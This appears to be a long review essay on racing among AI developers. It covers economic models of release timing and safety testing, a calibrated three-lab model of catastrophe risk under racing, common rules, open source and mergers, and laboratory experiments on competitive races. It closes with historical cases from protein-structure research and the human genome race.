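In one example, two firms face a 13% risk that a product is unsafe, a test catches 65% of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps only 55% of the market. If both firms release early, each expects $0.22 billion. If both test first, each expects $0.06 billion, because an unsafe product reaches the public whenever either test misses the problem. If only one releases early, it expects $0.05 billion, while its rival tests first, learns from the result and expects $0.39 billion. Each firm therefore does better by testing first, whatever its rival does. Both test, and together they expect $0.12 billion instead of the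 $0.44 billion they would expect if both released early.

A single developer with one product would release it immediately in this case, since it expects $0.44 billion from doing so and $0.415 billion from testing first. The two firms could do better than this without merging if they shared their test results and both held back when either test found a problem. They would then catch 88% of unsafe products. Waiting would be worth $0.71 billion to them together, and neither would gain by releasing early. Choi and colleagues don't consider this option, because the firms in their model keep test results private. Sharing results would require honest reporting, and it would catch fewer problems if both tests tended to miss the same ones.

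Too little early release is mainly a concern for products whose harm is limited and reversible. When the potential harm is very large and both periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if nobody releases early. Developers also can't learn from a rival's mistake if it kills everyone.

### When separate developers would get the timing right

We can compare a merger with making firms count harm to the public by changing the first example. Suppose each level of technology also raises the whole industry's profits by about 6%, and a disaster does four times as much damage outside the firms as inside them. The stopping rule then gives these results.

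| Who decides | Level at which development stops | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A planner | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| One owner, ignoring outsiders | 3.0 | 9% |
| Two rivals, ignoring outsiders | 5.2 to 13 | 24% to 82% |
| Two rivals, each charged four times its own loss | 1.9 to 2.6 | 3% to 7% |

The merger helps a lot, but charging the rivals for the harm to outsiders helps even more, because they then stop earlier than a single owner who ignores that harm. Nobody could collect the charge after a disaster, so a government would have to impose it in advance as a fee for taking the risk. The government could also forbid development beyond 0.6, the level the planner would choose. These numbers are invented, and the merger would compare better if the harm to outsiders were smaller.

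Rivals are most likely to stop or pace themselves without a merger or a rule if they can see each other's unreleased work, each believes the others would respond, and safety research isn't far behind. They also have to think the danger to themselves is high. In the pacing example, profit-seeking firms race when the hazard is below 5% a year. If a disaster would do four times as much damage to outsiders as to the firms, and the public's gains grow in line with profits, a planner would want the firms to pace themselves at any hazard above 1%. Between 1% and 5%, both the rivals and a single profit-seeking owner would race, so either case would need an outside limit.

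## A calibrated model of three racing AI labs

The models of stopping and releasing show which conditions matter, but not how much, because their numbers are invented. Gan calibrates a model of the race by choosing its numbers to match targets from a published scenario. In this model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Two labs take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance. A common rule for all three labs would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

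Gan doesn't model a merged project. The same formulas can describe one, though, and the answer depends heavily on what its owner wants.

### From computing power to danger

Gan calls the stretch between the two milestones the takeoff period, and measures capability on a scale from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab puts a constant share x of it into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, x is 50%. Four things then interact:

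- Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, so a lab needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast.
- Better models speed up research. The same chips achieve ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start. A full-speed lab therefore needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and only 3 for the second.
- Safety knowledge builds up month by month. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.
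- The hazard has two parts. State hazard comes from using models at the current level of capability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model that might behave in unforeseen ways, and it builds up with every gain in capability.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, compares the two parts to the dangers of a climb: each day spent high up is risky, and so is each stretch climbed. In symbols, the hazard rate is

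[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, h is state hazard, k is step hazard and S is safety knowledge. Gan sets the numbers so that the two parts contribute equally at full speed, and so that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the scale, which a full-speed lab crosses in 3 months.

Delay adds safety knowledge but also lengthens exposure. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay cuts cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period). At full speed, a month's delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through learning and adds 2.6 through exposure, so V is about 8.3 percentage points (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). V is lower for slower labs because they have less hazard left to remove.

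### When a racing lab would accept another month

If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this. The racing condition needs four more symbols:

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets it at one half.
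- κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time.

Suppose that one of the N labs considers arriving a month later, while its rivals keep to their plans.

1. Industry hazard falls by V/N, because the lab accounts for only one Nth of it.
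2. The lab loses r to discounting.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.

In equilibrium the gain equals the two losses. Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the calibrated numbers, a lab that delays by a month loses 0.25% to discounting and 2.5% to a lower chance of winning the prize, 2.75% in all. The lab's own delay removes only a third of V, so waiting is worthwhile only if V is at least 8.3%.

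A common rule delays every lab together. Hazard falls by the whole of V, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the only cost is r. The rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff therefore satisfies

V = r,

and it keeps slowing the labs until V has fallen to 0.25%. The racing labs stop slowing at a value 33 times as high.

| Arrangement | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
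|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop, yet the takeoff period is less than four times as long. This is because computing power keeps doubling whatever the labs do, so a slower lab reaches the later levels with many more chips. Gan's formula for the arrival date T, in months, is

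2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months.

Gan also recalibrates the model for a less dangerous technology, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%. The research share is 0.72%, which by the same formula means a takeoff period of about 48 months. Under the common rule, the remaining risk is similar in both cases because a more dangerous technology justifies a longer delay.

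### The safety externality and the contest

The racing condition has three parts. Discounting contributes 0.25% a month. The safety externality contributes (N − 1)r, or 0.50%, because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. Business stealing, the contest for the prize, contributes κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5%.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether one removes it before or after the externality, which is each lab's failure to count all the danger that its own research adds. Ending the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the danger, the chance falls to 33%, and ending the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, so the contest matters more on average. The order matters because the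 two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including its chance of the prize. In the 25% case the average falls to 44%, so the externality matters slightly more there.

This suggests that softening the contest could do a lot of good without a merger. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would take 29.4 months and run a 49% risk, which is slightly better than the result of going from three labs to two. A pledge to share windfall profits, like the one described earlier, softens the contest by making the prize smaller.

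### One careful lab, and the White House accord

If one lab alone cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Near the racing equilibrium with N labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is three times, exactly the prize that Gan assumes, so rivals in the calibrated case don't respond to small acts of restraint.

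A voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't last either, because at the common rule's pace another month of delay is worth only 0.25%. Each lab would accept the delay only if it were worth at least 8.3%.

Gan applies this reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026. Because the accord doesn't limit speed, the labs in the model race as before. The accord could still reduce risk if its audits led the companies to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4.1%.

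A fall of 21 points is worthwhile, and it is about as large as the effect of removing one of the three labs. But the accord doesn't require companies to spend five times as much on safety, and the model can't show whether audits would lead them to do so.

### If every lab published its findings

In the model, open source slows the labs to the 69-month pace without anyone limiting their speed. Gan defines open source as every lab publishing all its capability findings immediately, so that all the labs work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so the contest ends. Each lab's research also brings the whole industry's arrival forward and adds to their shared hazard in the same proportion. A lab deciding how much to contribute therefore makes the same comparison as in the common rule, and total research settles where V = r.

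Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start during the delay, and a lab that withholds some research has a reason to race again. Foreign developers can also read whatever the labs publish. Releasing the weights of a finished model is a much weaker step than publishing research, since it needn't reveal how the developer made the model or what it is working on next.

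### What a single owner would do

Gan's racing condition applies to two or more labs. Setting N = 1 removes the contest term and leaves V = r, the same as the common rule. Gan doesn't report a result for one lab, so this is an inference from the formula, but it makes sense because a single owner has nobody to beat and bears the industry's whole loss. An owner as patient as the labs would take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

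The inference also assumes that one lab is as dangerous as three going at the same pace. In a second version of Gan's model, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, so one lab carries a third of the danger of three. Setting N = 1 in that version gives V = 3r. The owner goes somewhat faster and finishes in 55 months, but the risk is only about 4% because only one lab can go wrong.

Neither version says what happens to the chips. Gan's labs each have their own computing power, unlike the firms in the fixed-pool model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and removing a lab removes its chips too. A real merger would pool them. Suppose that the merged project had three labs' computing power and still put half of it into research. Tripling the chips in the arrival formula gives

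2^(T/12) = 1 + √(1/3) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 2.06,

so T is about 12.5 months instead of 18. Gan doesn't make this calculation. The same hazard formulas put the chance of catastrophe at about 85%, compared with 75% for the three racing labs.

Two corrections could lower the 85% risk. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety, not the total amount. If tripling the number of safety chips helped as much as tripling the share, the risk would be about 74%, almost the same as in the race. If each lab adds a fixed amount of risk, having only one lab at the frontier would cut the 85% to about 47%. Both corrections together would cut it to about 36%.

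A patient owner wouldn't hurry like this, however many chips it had. Only the computing power used for research affects the arrival date, so an owner with three times as many chips would devote a third as large a share of them to research and still take 69 months. The table shows the choices of owners for whom delay matters more or less, calculated with Gan's formulas without the two corrections.

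| Owner of the merged project | Pooled computing power used for research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's delay costs it 0.25% | 0.02% | 69 | 6% |
| A month's delay costs it 2.75% | 1% | 37 | 33% |
| A month's delay costs it 8.3% | 17% | 18 | 75% |
| Keeps the racing labs' 50% share | 50% | 12.5 | 85% |

The third owner, which might be a government that fears a foreign project or a company with debts to repay, does exactly what the three racing labs did. Merging the labs removes one reason to hurry, but it also lets the new owner go faster than any of them could. A limit on speed would matter at least as much for this project as for the separate labs.

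### Who could wait 69 months?

A common rule that bound only American labs probably couldn't last that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, that source runs out as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan takes the 12 months as a calibration target from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the two sources aren't independent evidence.

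With at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is 28 points lower than with three labs racing but only 6 points lower than with two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, similarly argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A merged American project would have the same problem, although pooling chips might increase its lead.

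Current proposals are also much milder than the model's ideal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capability research at 15% of each company's computing power. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. In Gan's model, a 15% share throughout the takeoff period would mean about 25 months and a 58% risk.

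The timing of the delay may also matter. By Gan's formulas, about 11 of the 12 extra months under the 12-month rule fall in the first half of the capability scale. The AI Futures Project considers this backwards, because time is most useful late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI models can help with safety research. But in Gan's model with a foreign follower that keeps racing, two rules that concentrate the delay late in the takeoff make the world less safe even though they make the leader safer, because the follower can catch up when both have very capable AI.

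### Scenario judgements and a fitted race

The precise figures deserve little weight. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example", and Gan presents them as a scenario, not estimates. The lower figure, 25%, is a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

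How quickly safety research reduces risk is even less certain. The AI Futures Project guessed that the risk might fall to 40% if outside assessors judged each company's safety and the government capped the danger. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk equally, and uses this to calculate how much researchers must learn in a month. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such assessments would stop dangerous models, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If researchers learned a quarter less each month than Gan assumes, the three labs would race at 95% research and face an 89% risk, while the risk under the common rule would rise only to 7.4%.

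The common rule's good results also depend on safety knowledge staying useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another of Gan's papers on the same model, states the baseline assumption that safety knowledge never goes out of date or loses value for stronger models. If lessons from weak models turn out to be of little use for strong ones, years of delay at the start would achieve much less. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

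The racing speed is an assumption too. Gan supposes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and then chooses κ to produce that share, so the model can't be evidence that labs race this hard. (Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure for an AI company uses 64%, but that figure is also illustrative.) The risk isn't very sensitive to this choice. It would be 66% if the assumed share were 25%, and 79% if the share were 75%.

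The model can't be fitted when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the safety externality are then enough to push labs beyond 50% research without any contest. At a full-speed risk of 5%, the industry gains only 0.31% from a month's delay at that speed, barely more than the 0.25% it loses. If the lower survey figures are right, we should therefore expect much less benefit from either a common rule or a patient single owner.

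Gan's benchmark leaves out customers' gains and outsiders' losses. Customers' gains needn't change the answer if they only add to what is at stake, because a month's delay then loses 0.25% of a larger total and a catastrophe still loses all of it. Harm to outsiders does change the answer. If a catastrophe did additional harm worth four times the value of success, the public would want to keep waiting until V fell to 0.05%. But if advanced AI could save the 1% of people who would otherwise die each year, the public would lose roughly 0.33% for each month of waiting instead of 0.25%, which is still a small fraction of the 8.3% at which the racing labs stop slowing down.

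## Laboratory experiments on racing and safety

Gan assumes a level of effort for racing labs, and most of the other models assume that developers find the best response to their rivals. Experimenters can test such assumptions by paying people to play a simplified race. Their results suggest that rivalry makes people hurry, but nobody seems to have tested whether one project would be safer than two with the same total resources.

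### A safe or unsafe race for £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The main analysis covers 338 of them, 44% of whom were South African. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant, and in every round each chose Safe or Unsafe development.

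- Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Unsafe also pays more straight away. If both players choose the same option, each earns 1 point for Safe or 2 for Unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so an average race lasts nine rounds.
- The player with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, they share the prize.
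- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. The loser faces no such risk.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows what players can expect to earn if they never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Each player, both always Safe | Each player, both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
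|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a 10% risk, Unsafe is the better of these two plans whatever the rival does. At the higher risks, each player does best by choosing the same plan as the other, and both do much better if they both choose Safe than if they both choose Unsafe.

### What the players did

On average, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. This is surprising, because a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything in the 90% group, compared with 34% in the 60% group. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either.

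The 10% group chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) But the difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The researchers also recruited the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. At that ratio, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival chose Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after a rival chose Unsafe. Some of this may be because some pairs were reckless throughout. In a regression that accounts for such differences between pairs, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplies the odds by only about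 1.3 for a player who has just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual cutoff of 0.05).

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

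Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both of these patterns only after their planned tests found nothing. They also warn that each choice depends on everything earlier in the race, so the results don't show that one player's move caused the other's.

### A model of players who copy each other

To explain these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players gradually switch to strategies that earn more. There are four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. A player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

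1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f is what each strategy earns on average and β measures how reliably players move to the better one. They also occasionally pick a strategy at random.

When β is high, always choosing Unsafe wins out at 10% risk, the copier that starts Unsafe wins out at 60%, and the copier that starts Safe wins out at 90%. Always choosing Safe never does well in the model, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. This is another reason why safety might need to be conditional on what rivals do.

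The result at 90% depends on the game's rule that only the winner risks a setback. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, the copier that starts Safe stays half a step behind for the whole race. It never wins, so it avoids that risk, and its expected score is 16.6 points, compared with 11.8 for the winner. An AI developer can't protect itself from a global catastrophe by coming second, so the experiment leaves out the safety externality that is central to most of the AI models above.

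The model also fits the data only when its players are very erratic. With a high β, it predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90% risk, where real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The best fit has β = 0.01, which means a player switches to a strategy earning 20 points more only 55% of the time. Since the researchers chose this value to match the data, the fit shows only that copying could have produced the results. The model's prediction of larger differences at lower risks, which led the researchers to add the 10% group, was partly successful.

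### Leaders and followers in research races

Earlier experiments tested theories of research races without giving participants a choice about safety. In Zizzo (2002), *Racing with uncertainty*, participants played a patent race with several stages. In theory, the leader should invest more than the follower, and the race should come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widens. But leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and a wider gap didn't make the race more like a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they approached the end, as predicted, but investment rose with progress in general, which the theory doesn't explain.

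Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races that offer a series of prizes and have no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether rivals keep competing or one of them becomes a permanent leader. Participants reacted to these changes much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions one player became entrenched as leader. An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that investment was highest when rivals were close in the race and that participants overinvested on average.

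A more recent experiment shows more clearly how followers behave. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races to reach 16 points of knowledge. In each round a player could choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, with 2 costing four times as much as 1. If both players made some effort, each gained an extra point. In theory, tied players should make the maximum effort, and a player who is two or more points behind should give up, which lets the leader slow down.

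| Position | Effort predicted by theory | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead by two or more points (predicted), or by any amount (actual) | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind by two or more points (predicted), or by any amount (actual) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The predicted order held, but followers kept going and leaders worked harder than they needed to. Most of the followers' effort was wasted, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. The earlier theory that a small head start can end a race therefore seems to predict the winner correctly but underestimate how long the other side keeps spending.

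Rivalry lowers the players' combined earnings even when both follow the theory. In a long race from an equal start, they would earn 10.4 points between them, compared with 16.8 if they worked together to maximise their total. A single owner of both teams could in principle collect the full 16.8.

Two other results bear on whether rivals can restrain themselves:

- In *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), some players saw what others had invested before choosing their own investment. Theory says that first movers should invest heavily and later movers should back off. Instead, later movers responded aggressively to large investments, and first movers learned to invest less. Adding more stages at which players could see each other's investments reduced total spending, which is mildly encouraging for proposals to make AI companies more transparent.
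- Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo, in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as the finishing line came near. An agreement between AI companies might be under most strain at the same point, which is also when the danger is likely to be greatest.

### People acting alone and with rivals

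The investment experiment in *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) comes closest to testing a single project. It gave 72 students an opportunity whose value moved at random, tended to rise, and could vanish at any moment. Investing cost each student between 50 and 80 points. Everyone played some periods alone and others in groups of three, where the first to invest took the whole profit.

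When students had rivals, the median value at which they invested was about 66 or 67. When they played alone, it was about 80 in one version and 87 in another, where waiting was more worthwhile. Students played alone both before and after the competitive periods, with similar results, so practice probably doesn't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that people act sooner when someone else might get there first. But students acting alone also invested much too early. With an average cost of 65, the best plan was to wait for a value of about 98 in the first version and 117 in the second. If the managers of a single AI project were similarly impatient, models that assume a perfectly patient owner would overestimate the benefit of a merger.

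The experiment can't show more than this about AI because it had no safety choice, no harm to anyone else, and no resources for a merged team to pool.

### The missing comparison

To test consolidation, an experiment would need to keep the people, resources and danger the same and change only how the people and resources are organised. One way is to turn the earlier fixed-pool example into a game. Each group has four people, who start with 50 points each and control a pool of computer chips between them. As before, a team's chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first equals the share of its chips that it spends on speed. A catastrophe takes everyone's 50 points, while a safe finish earns the winning team 100. One "year" lasts ten seconds, and each year there is roughly a 5% chance that the prize disappears, which gives people a reason to hurry.

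The researchers would assign groups at random to three arrangements:

- **One team.** All four people control the whole pool and share the prize.
- **Two teams.** Each pair controls half the pool, and the winning pair takes the prize.
- **Two teams under a common rule.** This is the same, except that the software stops either pair from spending more than 8.8% on speed.

If everyone maximises their team's expected points, one team spends 8.8% on speed and two teams spend 21.4%. The single team is more careful than the lone firm in the earlier example because its members together have 200 points to lose, not 100. The group expects to gain about 47 points with one team and 29 with two. The common rule gives the same result as one team, so in theory a merger has no advantage over the rule. The experiment would test whether real teams are this careful when they have no rivals.

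A few variations would cover other parts of the argument. Letting teams break the rule with some chance of being caught would test enforcement. Giving the single team only half the chips would show what happens if one laboratory closes instead of merging. Adding bystanders, who lose money in a catastrophe but have no say, would test whether a single team ignores harm to outsiders.

These experiments would not be very expensive. If groups' choices varied as much as individuals' did in the 2026 experiment, about 57 groups per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference between one team and two. That is roughly 700 people, and paying them at the 2026 rates would cost less than £5,000. Showing that a common rule works as well as a merger would take more groups, because the researchers would have to rule out even a small difference.

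### From small stakes to companies

Experiments like these are best at showing whether an incentive changes behaviour at all. In the investment experiment, the same students acted sooner when they had rivals, so differences in personality can't explain the change. Company leaders might respond to rivalry more or less strongly than students did, but it would be surprising if they didn't respond at all.

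The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. People might be far more careful if they risked losing a company or dying in a catastrophe rather than losing a £2 prize. They might also think harder. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a student competing with two others would lose less than a cent per period by using a simple rule of thumb instead of the best strategy. A company with billions of dollars at stake has more reason to work out the best strategy, and can pay people to do so.

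Companies also make decisions in groups. In part of the data in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, a Purdue University dissertation, groups gave up on an uncertain experiment sooner than individuals did. A test in which one student represents a whole AI project could therefore be misleading, so the design above uses teams.

Finally, people in a laboratory can practise. Kassab and Xie's players behaved more as the theory predicts in the second half of each session, while the students in the investment experiment accepted smaller and smaller profits as they gained experience. AI developers can't learn from repeated catastrophes if the first one ends the race, so people's behaviour in the first few rounds may be more relevant than their later habits.

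## Evidence from past research races and single projects

Students racing for a £2 prize may not behave like organisations with billions of dollars at stake. Larger examples from past research include a race to publish the shapes of proteins, a race to read the human genome, and an atomic bomb project that continued after its main rival had given up.

### Rushed protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition to publish first makes research worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional protein shapes they work out. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the result, and it scores each structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the X-ray data can resolve.

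Their sample contains 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting, from facts known in advance, how often other scientists would cite the structure. They counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited the same or a nearly identical structure by the time the first team's became public. Compared with proteins near the bottom of the range (the 10th percentile of potential), proteins near the top (the 90th) differed in three ways:

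- They were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of about 60%.
- Teams finished them more than two months sooner.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of proteins, in case important ones are harder to solve, and the results barely changed. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover many different proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures falls less steeply as potential rises than the quality of other scientists' structures does. Hill and Stein estimate that if the other scientists had behaved like these groups, the most promising structures would have been more than half a standard deviation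 better.

A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random subset that another team was almost certainly working on it. That group planned to spend 11 months on the project, while those who expected no rival planned to spend 17. The group expecting a rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the quality checks they said they would do, although scientists may be reluctant to admit to skipping checks. Most other fields showed similar effects in the wider survey of 8,237 researchers.

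Rushing is expensive in this field because a poor structure usually can't be corrected without growing new crystals and starting again. Assuming each structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that repeat work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the cost per structure is also uncertain. The lower figures seem more believable because the highest ones include all of the roughly 55,000 repeats. Only about 20,000 repeats improved on the original, and some of those may have been better more because of better equipment than because the original was rushed. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear.

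Scientists hurry like this even though second place is worth a lot. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. So AI companies may still have reason to rush even if several of them can sell competing models.

Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, the most uncertain step in finding its structure, other teams usually left it to finish the work. Hill and Stein point out that this let several teams compete while the outcome was uncertain, then let one work without fear of losing. The custom resembles Judd and colleagues' patent rule, which gives a firm exclusive rights once it has made enough progress. It broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

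Hill and Stein don't conclude that science needs less competition overall, because rivalry may also attract talent and effort. Their evidence also doesn't specifically support a merger, because the structural genomics groups were several separate organisations. They differed from other groups in having a weaker reward for being first.

### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, announced that it would do this in three years. By September the public project had moved its deadline for the complete sequence up to 2003, with a rough draft due in 2001.

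In Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*, Mark Guyer of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) says of the decision to release a rough draft that "it would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". The project's leaders had previously refused to release data until they were of high quality. Within days of Celera's launch, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, also raised its target for the laboratory it funded from a sixth of the genome to a third, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*.

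But some of the speedup was already under way. The Wellcome Trust was considering a request for more money when the news broke. NHGRI's press release for the new plan, *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), describes a year and a half of planning, which therefore began before Celera existed. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing, reports that two of the project's leading scientists already believed in the mid-1990s that it could finish before 2005. When the project later brought the draft forward by another 18 months, its leaders credited efficient sequencing and some other researchers credited the race, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*.

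Rivalry probably did bring the draft forward, but it had less to do with the 2003 finishing date, which the project met. The rough draft also did less harm than a rushed protein structure, because scientists could fill its gaps later without starting again. Similarly, whether haste does lasting damage in AI may depend on whether developers can repair a flawed model after release, before it does harm.

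Celera also used a different method. It broke the whole genome into random fragments and used computers to reassemble them, while the public project first mapped larger pieces. The computer scientist Eugene Myers and the geneticist James Weber had proposed the whole-genome method for human DNA in 1997, but the public project's leaders rejected it, and Myers then went to work for Celera. Celera is a good example of a separate company pursuing an idea that the managers of a large project had turned down. But it wasn't a clean test of the method, because Celera used the public project's data to help assemble its draft.

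The public project had its own problems with duplication, since it was really a federation of laboratories in several countries. *The Bermuda Triangle* describes early mappers working on overlapping sections with different methods. From 1996 the laboratories announced on a shared website which regions they planned to sequence. They later limited each laboratory's claims to about three times what it had released the year before, so that nobody could reserve a region and leave it unsequenced. They also agreed to release data daily and to check each other's raw data for errors. Joining one project didn't remove duplication by itself, because the laboratories also needed rules of a kind that separate organisations could adopt.

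### What Celera's control of genes cost

From 2001 to 2003, Celera controlled access to the genes it had sequenced but the public project had not. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence for commercial discoveries. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, even though they knew the public project would soon release the same genes for free.

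*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) measured how Celera's intellectual property affected later research. Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. By 2009 they had averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

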